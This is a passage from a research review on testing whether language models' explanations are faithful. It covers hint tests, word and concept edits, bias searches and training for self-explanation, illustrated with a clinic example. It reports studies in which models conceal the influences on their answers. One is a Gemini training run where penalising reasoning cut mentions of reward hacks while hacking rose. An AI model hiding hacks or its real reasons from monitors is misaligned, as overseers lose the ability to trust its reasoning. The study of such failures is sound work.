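| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 67.6% | 75.1% | 62.8% |
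| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 580 | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the pipeline but seventh under Sonnet. Most of that drop must come from replies that mention the hint without appearing to rely on it. Sonnet accepted 96.4% of the model's replies to the grader hint but only 24.2% of its replies to the sycophancy hint. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth under the pipeline to third under Sonnet.

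The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. QwQ-32B and Seed-1.6-Flash take the last two places under both classifiers, but the ranks of Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B are not stable. *Lie to Me* is therefore only partly right to call the relative rankings stable.

Conclusions about the hints depend just as much on the scoring method. Using Sonnet's classifications, Young finds that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking, and suggests that admitting deference to an expert may conflict with their training to reason independently. Under the pipeline's scoring, however, sycophancy has the highest acknowledgment rate of the five hints.

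The consistency hint has a low rate under both classifiers, but some of its 650 cases may not have been caused by the hint. Young also tried a sixth hint, which only reordered the options so that the chosen wrong answer came first, and models switched to that answer 186 times. Some of these switches were probably chance, since any change to the prompt can change a model's answer, and a model that switched by chance has no influence to admit. If chance produced a similar number of switches under the consistency hint, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases.

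Comparisons between studies are riskier still. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's. Different classifiers explain part of the gap, but Young's hints were also more explicit (the grader hint was a plain English sentence, whereas Chen and colleagues used a snippet of code), and the version of DeepSeek-R1 may have changed between the studies. The results neither contradict each other nor show that the model became more open.

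Another objection to treating a missing acknowledgement as unfaithfulness is that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025). For example, a model might describe the reasoning that the hint prompted without naming the hint. This is a fair defence of an incomplete explanation, but it is weaker here than for most omissions. The test keeps only cases in which the answer changed when the hint appeared, so the omitted hint probably decided the answer.

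### When models stop following hints

The test needs models that follow misleading hints, and Mayne and colleagues argue that these will become rarer as models improve. This "vanishing signal problem", as they call it, also affects tests that look for errors in a model's reasoning. As evidence that developers have run into it, they quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They propose scoring explanations by how well they help someone predict the model's other answers, which doesn't require the model to make a mistake.

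A small sample makes the score imprecise. If 70% of 1,000 usable replies acknowledge the hint, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 50 usable replies, it is about 13 points. The usable replies may also be unrepresentative, because a strong model will probably follow a hint mainly on questions where it was already unsure.

Young's results suggest that the problem did not yet affect the models in that study, which ran in February and March 2026. Even MiniMax-M2.5, the most resistant, produced 554 usable replies. The more accurate models did not reliably resist hints either. Qwen3.5-27B answered 84.6% of the original questions correctly and followed hints most often, while Seed-1.6-Flash answered 71.8% correctly and followed them second least. But the hints were blunt, and none of the 12 models was a leading closed model, the kind that most concerns Mayne and colleagues.

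Following a hint can also be sensible, so better training should not always remove the habit. A professor's opinion and an answer key are both evidence about the answer. A very capable model might give weight to both, and researchers could still check whether it admits doing so. Better models are more likely to stop following crude hints, such as a pattern in the order of the options, than hints that a careful person would also consider.

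A related weakness is that the acknowledgement rate ignores how often a model follows hints. Each model in Young's study received 2,490 prompts with one of the five text hints. Qwen3.5-27B followed the hint in 1,308 of them, and Sonnet found no acknowledgement in 31.7% of those cases. That is about 415 cases of unacknowledged influence, or 17% of all the prompts. Seed-1.6-Flash has by far the worst acknowledgement rate in the table, but it followed only 612 hints, so its unacknowledged cases come to about 369, or 15% of the prompts. For MiniMax-M2.5 the share is 6%, although its acknowledgement rate is only five points higher than Qwen3.5-27B's. Someone deciding which model to use would probably care more about these shares than about the rates in the table. The shares also remain meaningful when a model hardly ever follows hints, because they approach zero.

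### Training that changes what models admit

What a model admits can also change independently of what it does. Google found an example when it went back to an existing training run to estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. In that run, described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the reasoning. These shortcuts, called *reward hacks*, earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

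Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking much less. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

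The size of the drop also depends on what one counts. Suppose the number of hacks rose in line with the features in the solutions, from 100 to 126. The unmentioned hacks would then have increased from about 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Mentioned hacks would have dropped by 10%, compared with 61% for the vocabulary. The model may have gone on mentioning most of its hacks, but in fewer or less obvious words. A keyword search, which is the easiest and most common way to monitor large amounts of text, would exaggerate such a change.

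This was a small run that was not used for any Google product, and it involved no planted hints. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found a different mismatch when they used reinforcement learning to train models to exploit hints that led to higher rewards. The models used the hints far more often but still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

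A developer could also raise a model's score without making its explanations more accurate, by training it to say in every reply that it took any suggestions in the prompt into account. A keyword search would then give it a nearly perfect score, and a judge model might also accept the statement if it claimed that the suggestions had been decisive. The standard test can't detect this because it includes only cases where the hint changed the answer. The clinic could check by reading the explanations for the 800 patients that it set aside. If many of them credit the senior cardiologist with an answer that the model had also given without the hint, the model is reporting an influence that the test did not find, and its 60% acknowledgement rate means much less than it seems to.

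## Editing the input and checking whether the explanation names what mattered

With a planted hint, the doctors test an influence they added. They may care more about facts already in the record, such as the chest pain or the cholesterol reading, and they can test those by changing one fact at a time and recording how far the prediction moves. If the model's probability for "heart disease" falls from 75% to 15% when they remove the chest pain, the chest pain mattered a great deal, and an explanation that omits it is missing something important. If deleting the cholesterol reading changes nothing, the explanation should not rely on it.

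The measured effect is a proxy for the true reason, which nobody can observe. It shows that a fact made a difference, but not how the model used it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many tests described as faithfulness tests actually measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. This is a fair description of what the tests observe, so a good score can't prove that an explanation describes the model's inner workings. A bad score is more informative because it can show that an explanation is probably wrong.

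### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) built an automatic test on this idea. They insert a word or short phrase into the input and check whether the prediction changes. If it changes but the explanation of the new prediction doesn't mention the insertion, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

One of their examples comes from e-SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony. The model labelled "A tall person in a suit" neutral, with the explanation that not all men are tall. Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the label to "contradiction", which makes sense because the man's suit was black, but the explanation was still about height: "A man is not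 a tall person".

The researchers trained a small language model, T5-base, to find insertions that change a prediction, and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. They tested four explanation systems, also built on T5-base. In the worst result, on common-sense questions, they found an insertion that changed the prediction for 67% of the questions. The explanation did not mention the insertion in 88% of those cases, so the test caught an unfaithful explanation for 59% of all questions. The highest overall rate was 37% for e-SNLI and 52% for ComVE, in which the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense.

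These percentages depend on how many insertions the researchers try. Atanasova and colleagues tried four candidates in each of four positions. More attempts could have found more failures, so they warn against reading the figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. An insertion can also change the prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence, and an explanation that cites that part might then be correct. The researchers expect this to be rare but did not test it.

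They also tried the reverse, building a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. Depending on the system, this changed 23% to 40% of the predictions, which suggests the stated reasons were often not enough to produce the original answer.

### Measuring the size of the shift

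Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out two faults in the word-insertion test. The test considers only whether the answer changes, not how much its probability shifts, so it may count a word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as decisive and ignore one that raises it from 1% to 49%. A model can also pass every time by repeating the entire input as its explanation, because the explanation will then always mention the inserted word.

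Their *Correlational Counterfactual Test* (CCT) corrects both faults. For each insertion, they measure how far the model's probabilities move, using the total variation distance:

shift = ½ × Σ |probability after − probability before|, summed over the possible answers

They then record whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1) or not (0), and calculate the correlation between the two over all insertions:

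CCT = Σ (shift − mean shift)(mention − mean mention) / √[Σ (shift − mean shift)² × Σ (mention − mean mention)²]

The result is positive if explanations tend to mention the words that moved the prediction and leave out the words that did not.

Suppose the clinic removes five words from the man's record, one at a time, and compares the shifts in the prediction with two possible explanations. The probability of heart disease starts at 0.75. Removing "exertional" lowers it to 0.15, and removing "flat" lowers it to 0.45. Only these two removals reverse the answer.

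| Word removed | Shift | Terse explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| exertional | 0.60 | named | named |
| flat | 0.30 | named | named |
| cholesterol | 0.05 | – | named |
| male | 0.05 | – | named |
| Tuesday (day of the visit) | 0 | – | named |

A yes-or-no test gives both explanations full marks, because both name the two words that reversed the answer. It doesn't penalize the long explanation for also citing the day of the week. A model that cannot identify which words mattered can therefore score well by naming more of them. Naming two of the five words at random will catch 40% of the decisive words on average, while naming all five will catch 100%.

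For the correlation, the mean shift is 0.2 and the terse explanation's mean mention is 0.4, so

numerator = (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.6) + (−0.15 × −0.4) + (−0.15 × −0.4) + (−0.2 × −0.4) = 0.50

denominator = √(0.255 × 1.2) ≈ 0.55

and the terse explanation scores about 0.90. The long explanation has no correlation at all, because it treats all five words alike and both the numerator and the denominator are zero. (In the real test, each insertion gets its own explanation and the correlation runs over thousands of them, so a model that mentions almost everything will usually score close to zero.)

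The experiments produced the same contrast. Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with long human-written explanations for the models to imitate. These are the results for the largest version, with 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), when it explained its answer afterwards:

| Dataset | Answer changed, word not mentioned | CCT |
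|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scored best on the yes-or-no test and worst on the correlation. Its explanations repeated large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words affected the prediction.

Like the keyword search for planted hints, this test detects only whether an explanation mentions a word, and it misses synonyms.

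### When the correlation favours short explanations

In the clinic's example, the terse explanation, which named "exertional" and "flat", scored 0.90. Leaving out "flat", which had a moderate effect, would have lowered the score only to 0.89. Adding "cholesterol" and "male", which had tiny effects, would have lowered it to 0.44.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) studied this problem across 75 models from 13 families. They first simplified the CCT by recording only whether the answer changed, not how far the probabilities moved. This version, the *phi-CCT*, also works for commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable. It accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores, so the borderline cases that motivated using probabilities have little effect on the overall scores.

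The correlation favours short explanations because most inserted words do nothing. On ComVE, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model from Alibaba. The formula for the phi-CCT shows why this matters. Let H be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, F the share of the other words that they mention, and k the number of influential words divided by the number of others. Then

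phi-CCT = √k × (H − F) / √[(H × k + F) × ((1 − H) × k + 1 − F)]

Suppose 140 of 10,000 inserted words change the answer. One model writes short explanations that mention 40% of these influential words and 2% of the others, while another writes long explanations that mention 80% and 20%.

| | Brief | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 56 of 140 | 112 of 140 |
| Other words mentioned | about 197 of 9,860 | 1,972 of 9,860 |
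| phi-CCT | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| phi-CCT if half the words had been influential | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The phi-CCT ranks the two models differently depending on how often the researchers' insertions happened to change the prediction. The brief model scores higher with the realistic mix of words and the long one scores higher with an even mix, although neither has changed how it explains anything. A doctor's preference might depend instead on the task, with long explanations better for finding hidden influences and brief ones better when there are thirty patients to see.

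As an alternative, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plot H against F for each level and measure the area under the outline of the points. This score, *F-AUROC*, does not depend on k and runs from 0.5, when mentions carry no information, to 1. The brief model in the table would score 0.69, the long one 0.80, and a model that could write in both styles 0.83.

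Larger models in the same family scored higher on F-AUROC, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the underlying tasks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar trend for counterfactual explanations, in which the model edits the input to reverse its own prediction. The correlation between a model's size and how often its edits worked was 0.87.

This result doesn't show that larger models are better at observing themselves, because the 2025 study used everyday common-sense tasks, for which a capable model's real reasons are probably also the most plausible ones. A model that had learned only to write plausible explanations would then be right most of the time. Siegel and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when people would disapprove of a model's real reasons.

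### Odd words and trivial wording

Random insertions often produce strange sentences. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues had a language model rank the edited sentences by how natural they were and kept the top 20%. For the later study they read a sample, found many still highly unnatural, and kept only the top 5%. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that unnatural text can trigger behaviour, such as a refusal, that the model would not show otherwise. A score based on such text may be weak evidence of how the model explains its answers about real patients' records.

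Even a natural edit can change an answer for no sensible reason. In one e-SNLI item, an older man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and Qwen 2.5 72B had to classify whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the text was edited to read "the greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, and its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Siegel and colleagues count this explanation as unfaithful because it did not mention "greyish".

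Herrewijnen and colleagues would call this prompt sensitivity, since language models sometimes change an answer when a comma is removed. They think researchers should measure it separately instead of treating every change as evidence about the model's reasons. But removing the word did change the answer, and an explanation based on sweeping doesn't show how fragile that answer was. These points can both be right, and the clinic could estimate how much of the effect is prompt sensitivity by also making edits that keep the meaning, such as adding a space or rewording a sentence. If these edits change the diagnosis as often as removing "exertional" does, the clinic has learned that the model is unstable, but not that it relies on exertional pain.

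### Editing whole facts

People usually explain a decision by citing facts, such as a candidate's experience or a patient's symptoms, rather than single words. A fact may be spread over several words or not tied to any in particular, so Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, edit what they call concepts. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials it preferred the woman 74% of the time, citing skills and age. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations before or after the swap mentioned gender.

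To find such cases systematically, they have a second language model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or replaced. They put each version to the tested model 50 times and then calculate two numbers for each concept:

- The *causal effect* is how much the distribution of answers changes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the edits. If removing a concept turns a 90–10 split between two answers into an even split, the divergence is about 0.51. If the split stays the same, it is 0.
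- The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason, for the original and the edited questions. GPT-4o makes this judgement too.

A language model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two numbers across the question's concepts. A question may have only a handful of concepts, so calculating a separate correlation for each question would be very unreliable. The researchers instead fit one statistical model to the whole dataset. They assume that concepts of the same kind, such as two different symptoms, have effects of similar size, and that a language model is about equally faithful on similar questions. This makes better use of limited data, but each question's score then depends partly on the other questions.

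They tested three models on 30 questions from each of two datasets. BBQ contains loaded questions about two people in an ambiguous situation, with added details that a model can use to rationalise a biased choice. MedQA's questions come from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true score with 90% probability if the statistical model is right.

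| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the least advanced of the three models, ranked first on both datasets, contrary to the trend for more capable models to give more faithful explanations. The intervals overlap so much that this ranking could easily be wrong. Still, the results don't support assuming that the trend extends to questions with tempting but unacceptable reasons.

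The individual cases are more useful than the averages. One BBQ question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with the measurements, and the models had to say who was "generally incompetent". All three almost always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth, both GPT models frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The situation was no less ambiguous than before, so the mention of wealth must have helped produce the cautious answer. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid answers that could be harmful. For GPT-4o, wealth had an effect of 0.64, but none of the explanations gave it as a reason.

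One medical question asked for the best long-term management of a 19-year-old cheerleader who had collapsed at practice, was alert on arrival at hospital and refused further treatment. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never gave it as a reason in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who relied on those explanations would have checked her vital signs rather than the mental status that had influenced the answer most.

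The method can miss facts when either one would be enough on its own. Suppose the clinic's model would answer "heart disease" given either the exertional pain or the flat ST segment. Removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both effects are measured as zero, and an explanation that correctly cites both facts gets a bad score. Single-word insertions have the same weakness. Matton and colleagues suggest editing several concepts together, but the number of edits grows quickly. Five facts can be removed one at a time in 5 ways, in pairs in 10 ways, and in any combination in 31 ways.

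### Searching for influences that nobody suspected

The clinic's doctors would probably think to test age and sex, but they might not think to test whether the referral letter's formal tone mattered. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such influences in three tasks: choosing job applicants to interview, approving loans and admitting students.

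A language model reads 30 sample applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggests concepts that might affect the outcome. For each concept, it describes how to edit an application to strengthen the concept or to weaken it. The tested model then decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning. The researchers report a concept as an *unverbalized bias* if it meets two conditions:

- Among the pairs with different decisions, significantly more go in one direction than in the other. They use McNemar's test and set a stricter threshold when they test more concepts.
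- The model cites the concept as a justification in no more than 30% of those pairs.

Comparing how many decisions change in each direction partly solves the problem of trivial wording. If a model's decisions change randomly whenever the text is edited, about as many should turn from rejection to approval as from approval to rejection. But the comparison misses real influences that cancel out. A model that favoured women for half of the jobs and men for the other half would appear unbiased, even if gender decided hundreds of applications.

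Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 to 2,500 applications per task and reported small effects, from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured female candidates without citing gender, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other.

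The search also found influences that earlier studies of these tasks had not tested. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description mentioned no language. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. The researchers call any systematic shift a bias and leave users of the results to judge whether it is unfair.

To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour 20 concepts, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly left out all 40 open ones. But the method relies heavily on language models, which make mistakes. A separate model rejected 42% of the suggested concepts because the edits changed more than intended, and some flawed edits probably got through. The judge that decided whether the reasoning cited a concept agreed with human labels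 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Two of the researchers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74.

The rule for citing a concept also has a loophole, because a model that dismisses a concept as "not a factor" has verbalized it under the formal definition. A model could therefore write that religion played no part, change its decision because of religion, and escape detection, even though this explanation is worse than not mentioning religion at all. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast comes close to an example, since it often noted an applicant's background in loan cases and called it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues describe it as the most transparent model, but they also list its disclaimers among the cases that the judge handles badly. Of the 30 concepts reported for the other six models, the method did not report 27 for Grok. Only 10 of those were left out because Grok mentioned them, and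 the other 17 had no significant effect on its decisions.

### Training models to name what mattered

Once a measure is automatic, developers can train a model to score well on it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They edited inputs by inserting a random word or adding a user's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They balanced the data to include equal numbers of edits that did and did not change the model's answer, so a model that always mentioned the edit would score no higher than one that never did.

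The researchers first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. For random words, the correlation between these replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But this training did not teach the models to report the word's influence when asked to explain their answers. They often gave generic explanations or wrote that the word had made no difference.

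The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning to give better explanations. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential edit or left out an edit that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. For random words, the phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For user opinions, the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61, and up to 0.69 on datasets that the models had not trained on. It gives the same three figures for the yes-or-no task, so one set may be a copying error.

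The gains carried over to new datasets much better than to new kinds of edit. Llama, trained on random words, reached only 0.18 on user opinions. Training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer either way, possibly because the models learned something about the edits instead of about their own decisions. The 2025 study had warned that a model trained on such scores might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, because those are the words researchers insert.

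There is even less evidence that the gains carry over to other measures. Training on explanations modestly improved the yes-or-no replies, but the main results include no other measure of faithfulness, such as F-AUROC or the concept-level correlation. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how plausible people found the new explanations, or whether the models still did their original tasks as well as before.

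The phi-CCT gains may also overstate the improvement. The researchers labeled which edits were influential before training and did not update the labels. A model can match an old label by describing its decision better, or by changing its decision so that the old label becomes true. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from changed decisions, and they propose recalculating the labels at every step.

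Scores are higher on the balanced data than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose the trained Llama mentions 77% of influential words and 23% of the others, which would give a phi-CCT of 0.54 on balanced data. If only 1.4% of words were influential, as for Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, the same behaviour would score about 0.15, and the great majority of the words it mentioned would have had no influence on its answer.

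The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they did not mention the edit, since every extra word is a chance to mention something that had no effect. They did not copy more of the prompt. In the clinic example, a model trained this way might stop citing the day of the visit, but it might also stop explaining how chest pain and a flat ST segment point to heart disease, because the reward depends only on whether the explanation mentions the edit.

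## Restricting the answer to a word, a rule or a set of weights

Scoring a prose reply requires working out which facts it cites, and people, keyword searches and judge models can all get this wrong. The clinic could avoid this problem by restricting the answer. If the doctor asks for the most important word in the record, or for a weight between −100 and 100 for each finding, a short program can score the reply. But the restriction limits which reasons the model can give.

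### How a list changes the answers

Survey researchers have measured what happens when people choose from a list instead of answering in their own words. In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked comparable groups what they would most prefer in a job. Some answered freely, and others picked from a card with five items. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports the results.

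Of the people with the card, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. Among those who answered freely, 21.3% gave an answer in the nearest category, stimulating work, and only 1.8% mentioned promotion. Nearly 60% of the free answers fitted none of the five items on the card, whereas only about 1% of the people with the card gave an answer that was not on it. Many of those who answered freely said they wanted pleasant work, good conditions or a job they liked.

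The form of the question also affected comparisons between groups. With the card, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement, but the free answers showed no such difference. Schuman and Presser then rewrote the list using the free answers, but the new list still covered only 58% of what people said without the card.

Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-designed closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. But Salganik, in *Wiki surveys*, says closed questions dominate because free answers are expensive to code, not because closed questions have been proven to measure better.

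### One diagnosis in three forms

The clinic's model has already given its reasons in prose: chest pain and a flat ST segment, which suggest poor blood supply, and high cholesterol. If the doctor asks for the one word in the record that mattered most, the model might answer "exertional". If she asks for weights, it might return 100 for exertional pain, 50 for the flat ST segment, 8 for cholesterol, 8 for sex and 0 for blood pressure. The three forms can express different facts about the decision:

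| Fact | Prose | One word | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exertional pain mattered most | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It mattered twice as much as the ST segment | Roughly | No | Yes |
| The ST segment counted only because of the pain | Yes | No | No |
| Both findings suggest poor blood supply | Yes | No | No |
| The record came from a well-known public dataset | Yes | No | No |

The weights are the most precise, because each one implies how far a finding should move the prediction. But in a weighted sum, a finding's effect doesn't depend on the other findings, so the sum can't represent a finding that matters only in combination with another. Neither restricted form can include a remark like Gemini 3 Pro's that a diabetes record came from the Pima dataset.

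### Important words, redactions and edits

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, chose three restricted forms that they could check by running the same model again. Their results are now history, since they tested 2023 versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, but later studies have reused the method. For a film review that a model has classified as negative, the three forms are:

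- *Important words.* The model lists the words without which the sentiment would be impossible to determine, and a program blanks them out.
- *Redaction.* The model blanks out the important words itself.
- *Counterfactual.* The model edits the review, with as few changes as possible, to make it positive.

The researchers then gave the altered review to the same model in a new session and allowed "unknown" as an answer. A word list or redaction passes if the model can no longer classify the review, and a counterfactual passes if the model now classifies it as positive. The new session matters because a chatbot that has just been asked for a positive review might answer "positive" for that reason alone.

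The score is the share of explanations that pass, counting only cases where the original prediction was correct. The researchers tested the models on film reviews, two sets of reading questions, and pairs of texts where the model decides whether one follows from the other. No model did well throughout, and the best form of explanation varied by model and task. On film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and redactions for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model wrote reliable counterfactuals only for film reviews, and reliable word lists only for the text pairs and one set of reading questions. A ranking of these models would therefore depend on which form the researchers picked.

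An explanation can also count as faithful without being informative. One reviewer called a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and complained about his Irish accent. Llama 2 was told to make few changes but wrote a completely new review that called the film a must-see. It classified this review as positive in the new session, so the explanation counted as faithful, though it did not show which of the original words had mattered.

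Another doubt is that the standard prompt asked for the most important words "for determining the sentiment" without mentioning the model's own prediction. A model could answer as any reader of the review would, and pass whenever its prediction happened to depend on the obvious words. The researchers also tried asking what "you" or "a human" would decide, which changed the results very little.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how much larger a model's edits were than they needed to be. In one task, seven models predicted heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and total cholesterol. The researchers collected each model's predictions for all 1,936 combinations of values in their dataset, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. They then calculated

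excess distance = distance to the model's edited record − distance to the nearest record with the opposite prediction

on a scale where 1 is the full span of the dataset. Every edit by OpenAI's o3 reversed its prediction, but the average excess was 0.50. In 34% of cases, o3 simply moved to the highest or lowest values in the dataset. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the excess fell to 0.02 among edits that worked, but only about 40% of them did. No model found the exact smallest change for more than 19% of the patients.

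Suppose the clinic's model gives the explanation that it would have predicted "no heart disease" if a patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. If the model tends to make large edits, the doctor can't tell whether lowering the value to 130 would have been enough to change the prediction. She can't tell whether even 110 would have changed it if the model tends to make small edits.

### Training a model to name one word

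A model limited to a one-word answer cannot rewrite everything. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained two Tulu-2 models, based on Llama 2 and with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to choose that word well.

They needed a correct answer for each training example, and they got it from the model's own behaviour. In a tweet such as "I hate waking up early", they blanked out one word at a time and recorded how far the probability of the model's prediction fell:

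When the model had to name a word, the correct answer was the most influential word in the tweet, for example "hate". For redaction, the correct answer was the tweet with "hate" blanked out. For the counterfactual, the researchers had the model replace "hate" with a word that suited its second most likely prediction, such as "love".

Each model trained on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its other skills. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on the correct labels for the tweets instead of on explanations. An explanation passed if following it changed the model's prediction in a new session. These are the pass rates for the larger model on tweets:

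| Form | Before training | Trained on labels | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one word | 14.0% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| Redact one word | 11.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace one word | 30.3% | 27.0% | 59.5% |

Training on explanations raised the explanation score in 15 of 18 comparisons across both models, three tasks and three forms. Practice at classifying tweets did not improve the explanations.

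The 25.5% score for naming a word is not far below the highest possible score. When the researchers removed their own target words from a sample of 1,000 tweets, the larger model's prediction changed for only 30.4%. A tweet has two possible labels, so if removing the most influential word doesn't change the prediction, removing any other single word won't either. For roughly 70% of the tweets, then, no one-word answer could have passed, however accurately the model could explain its predictions. A low score can mean that a prediction depended on several words.

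The gains carried over between forms, so models trained only to name words in tweets also became better at redacting and replacing them. The researchers built all three sets of answers from the same influential word, so a model that had learned to find that word would improve in every form.

Transfer to other tasks was weaker. Training the larger model to name words in tweets raised its score by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news topics, but training on redactions or replacements did not reliably help with new tasks. When the larger model was allowed to list any number of words, training raised its score from 23.4% to 43.5%. None of these tests measured whether the model's prose explanations improved.

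The training may also have changed the predictions. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but on news topics the accuracy of one trained version of the larger model fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. If training made the model less sure of its answers, removing a word would change them more easily, and the score could rise even if the model chose words no better than before. The gains on tweets are more convincing because the larger model's accuracy rose on them.

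### Stating a rule and recognising one

A rule describes how a model treats many inputs. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) compared two ways of asking a model for its rule. They did most of the work by June 2023, so their results are also dated.

One study showed each model short strings of words labelled true or false by a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The model labelled new strings, then either picked the rule from two statements or wrote it in its own words.

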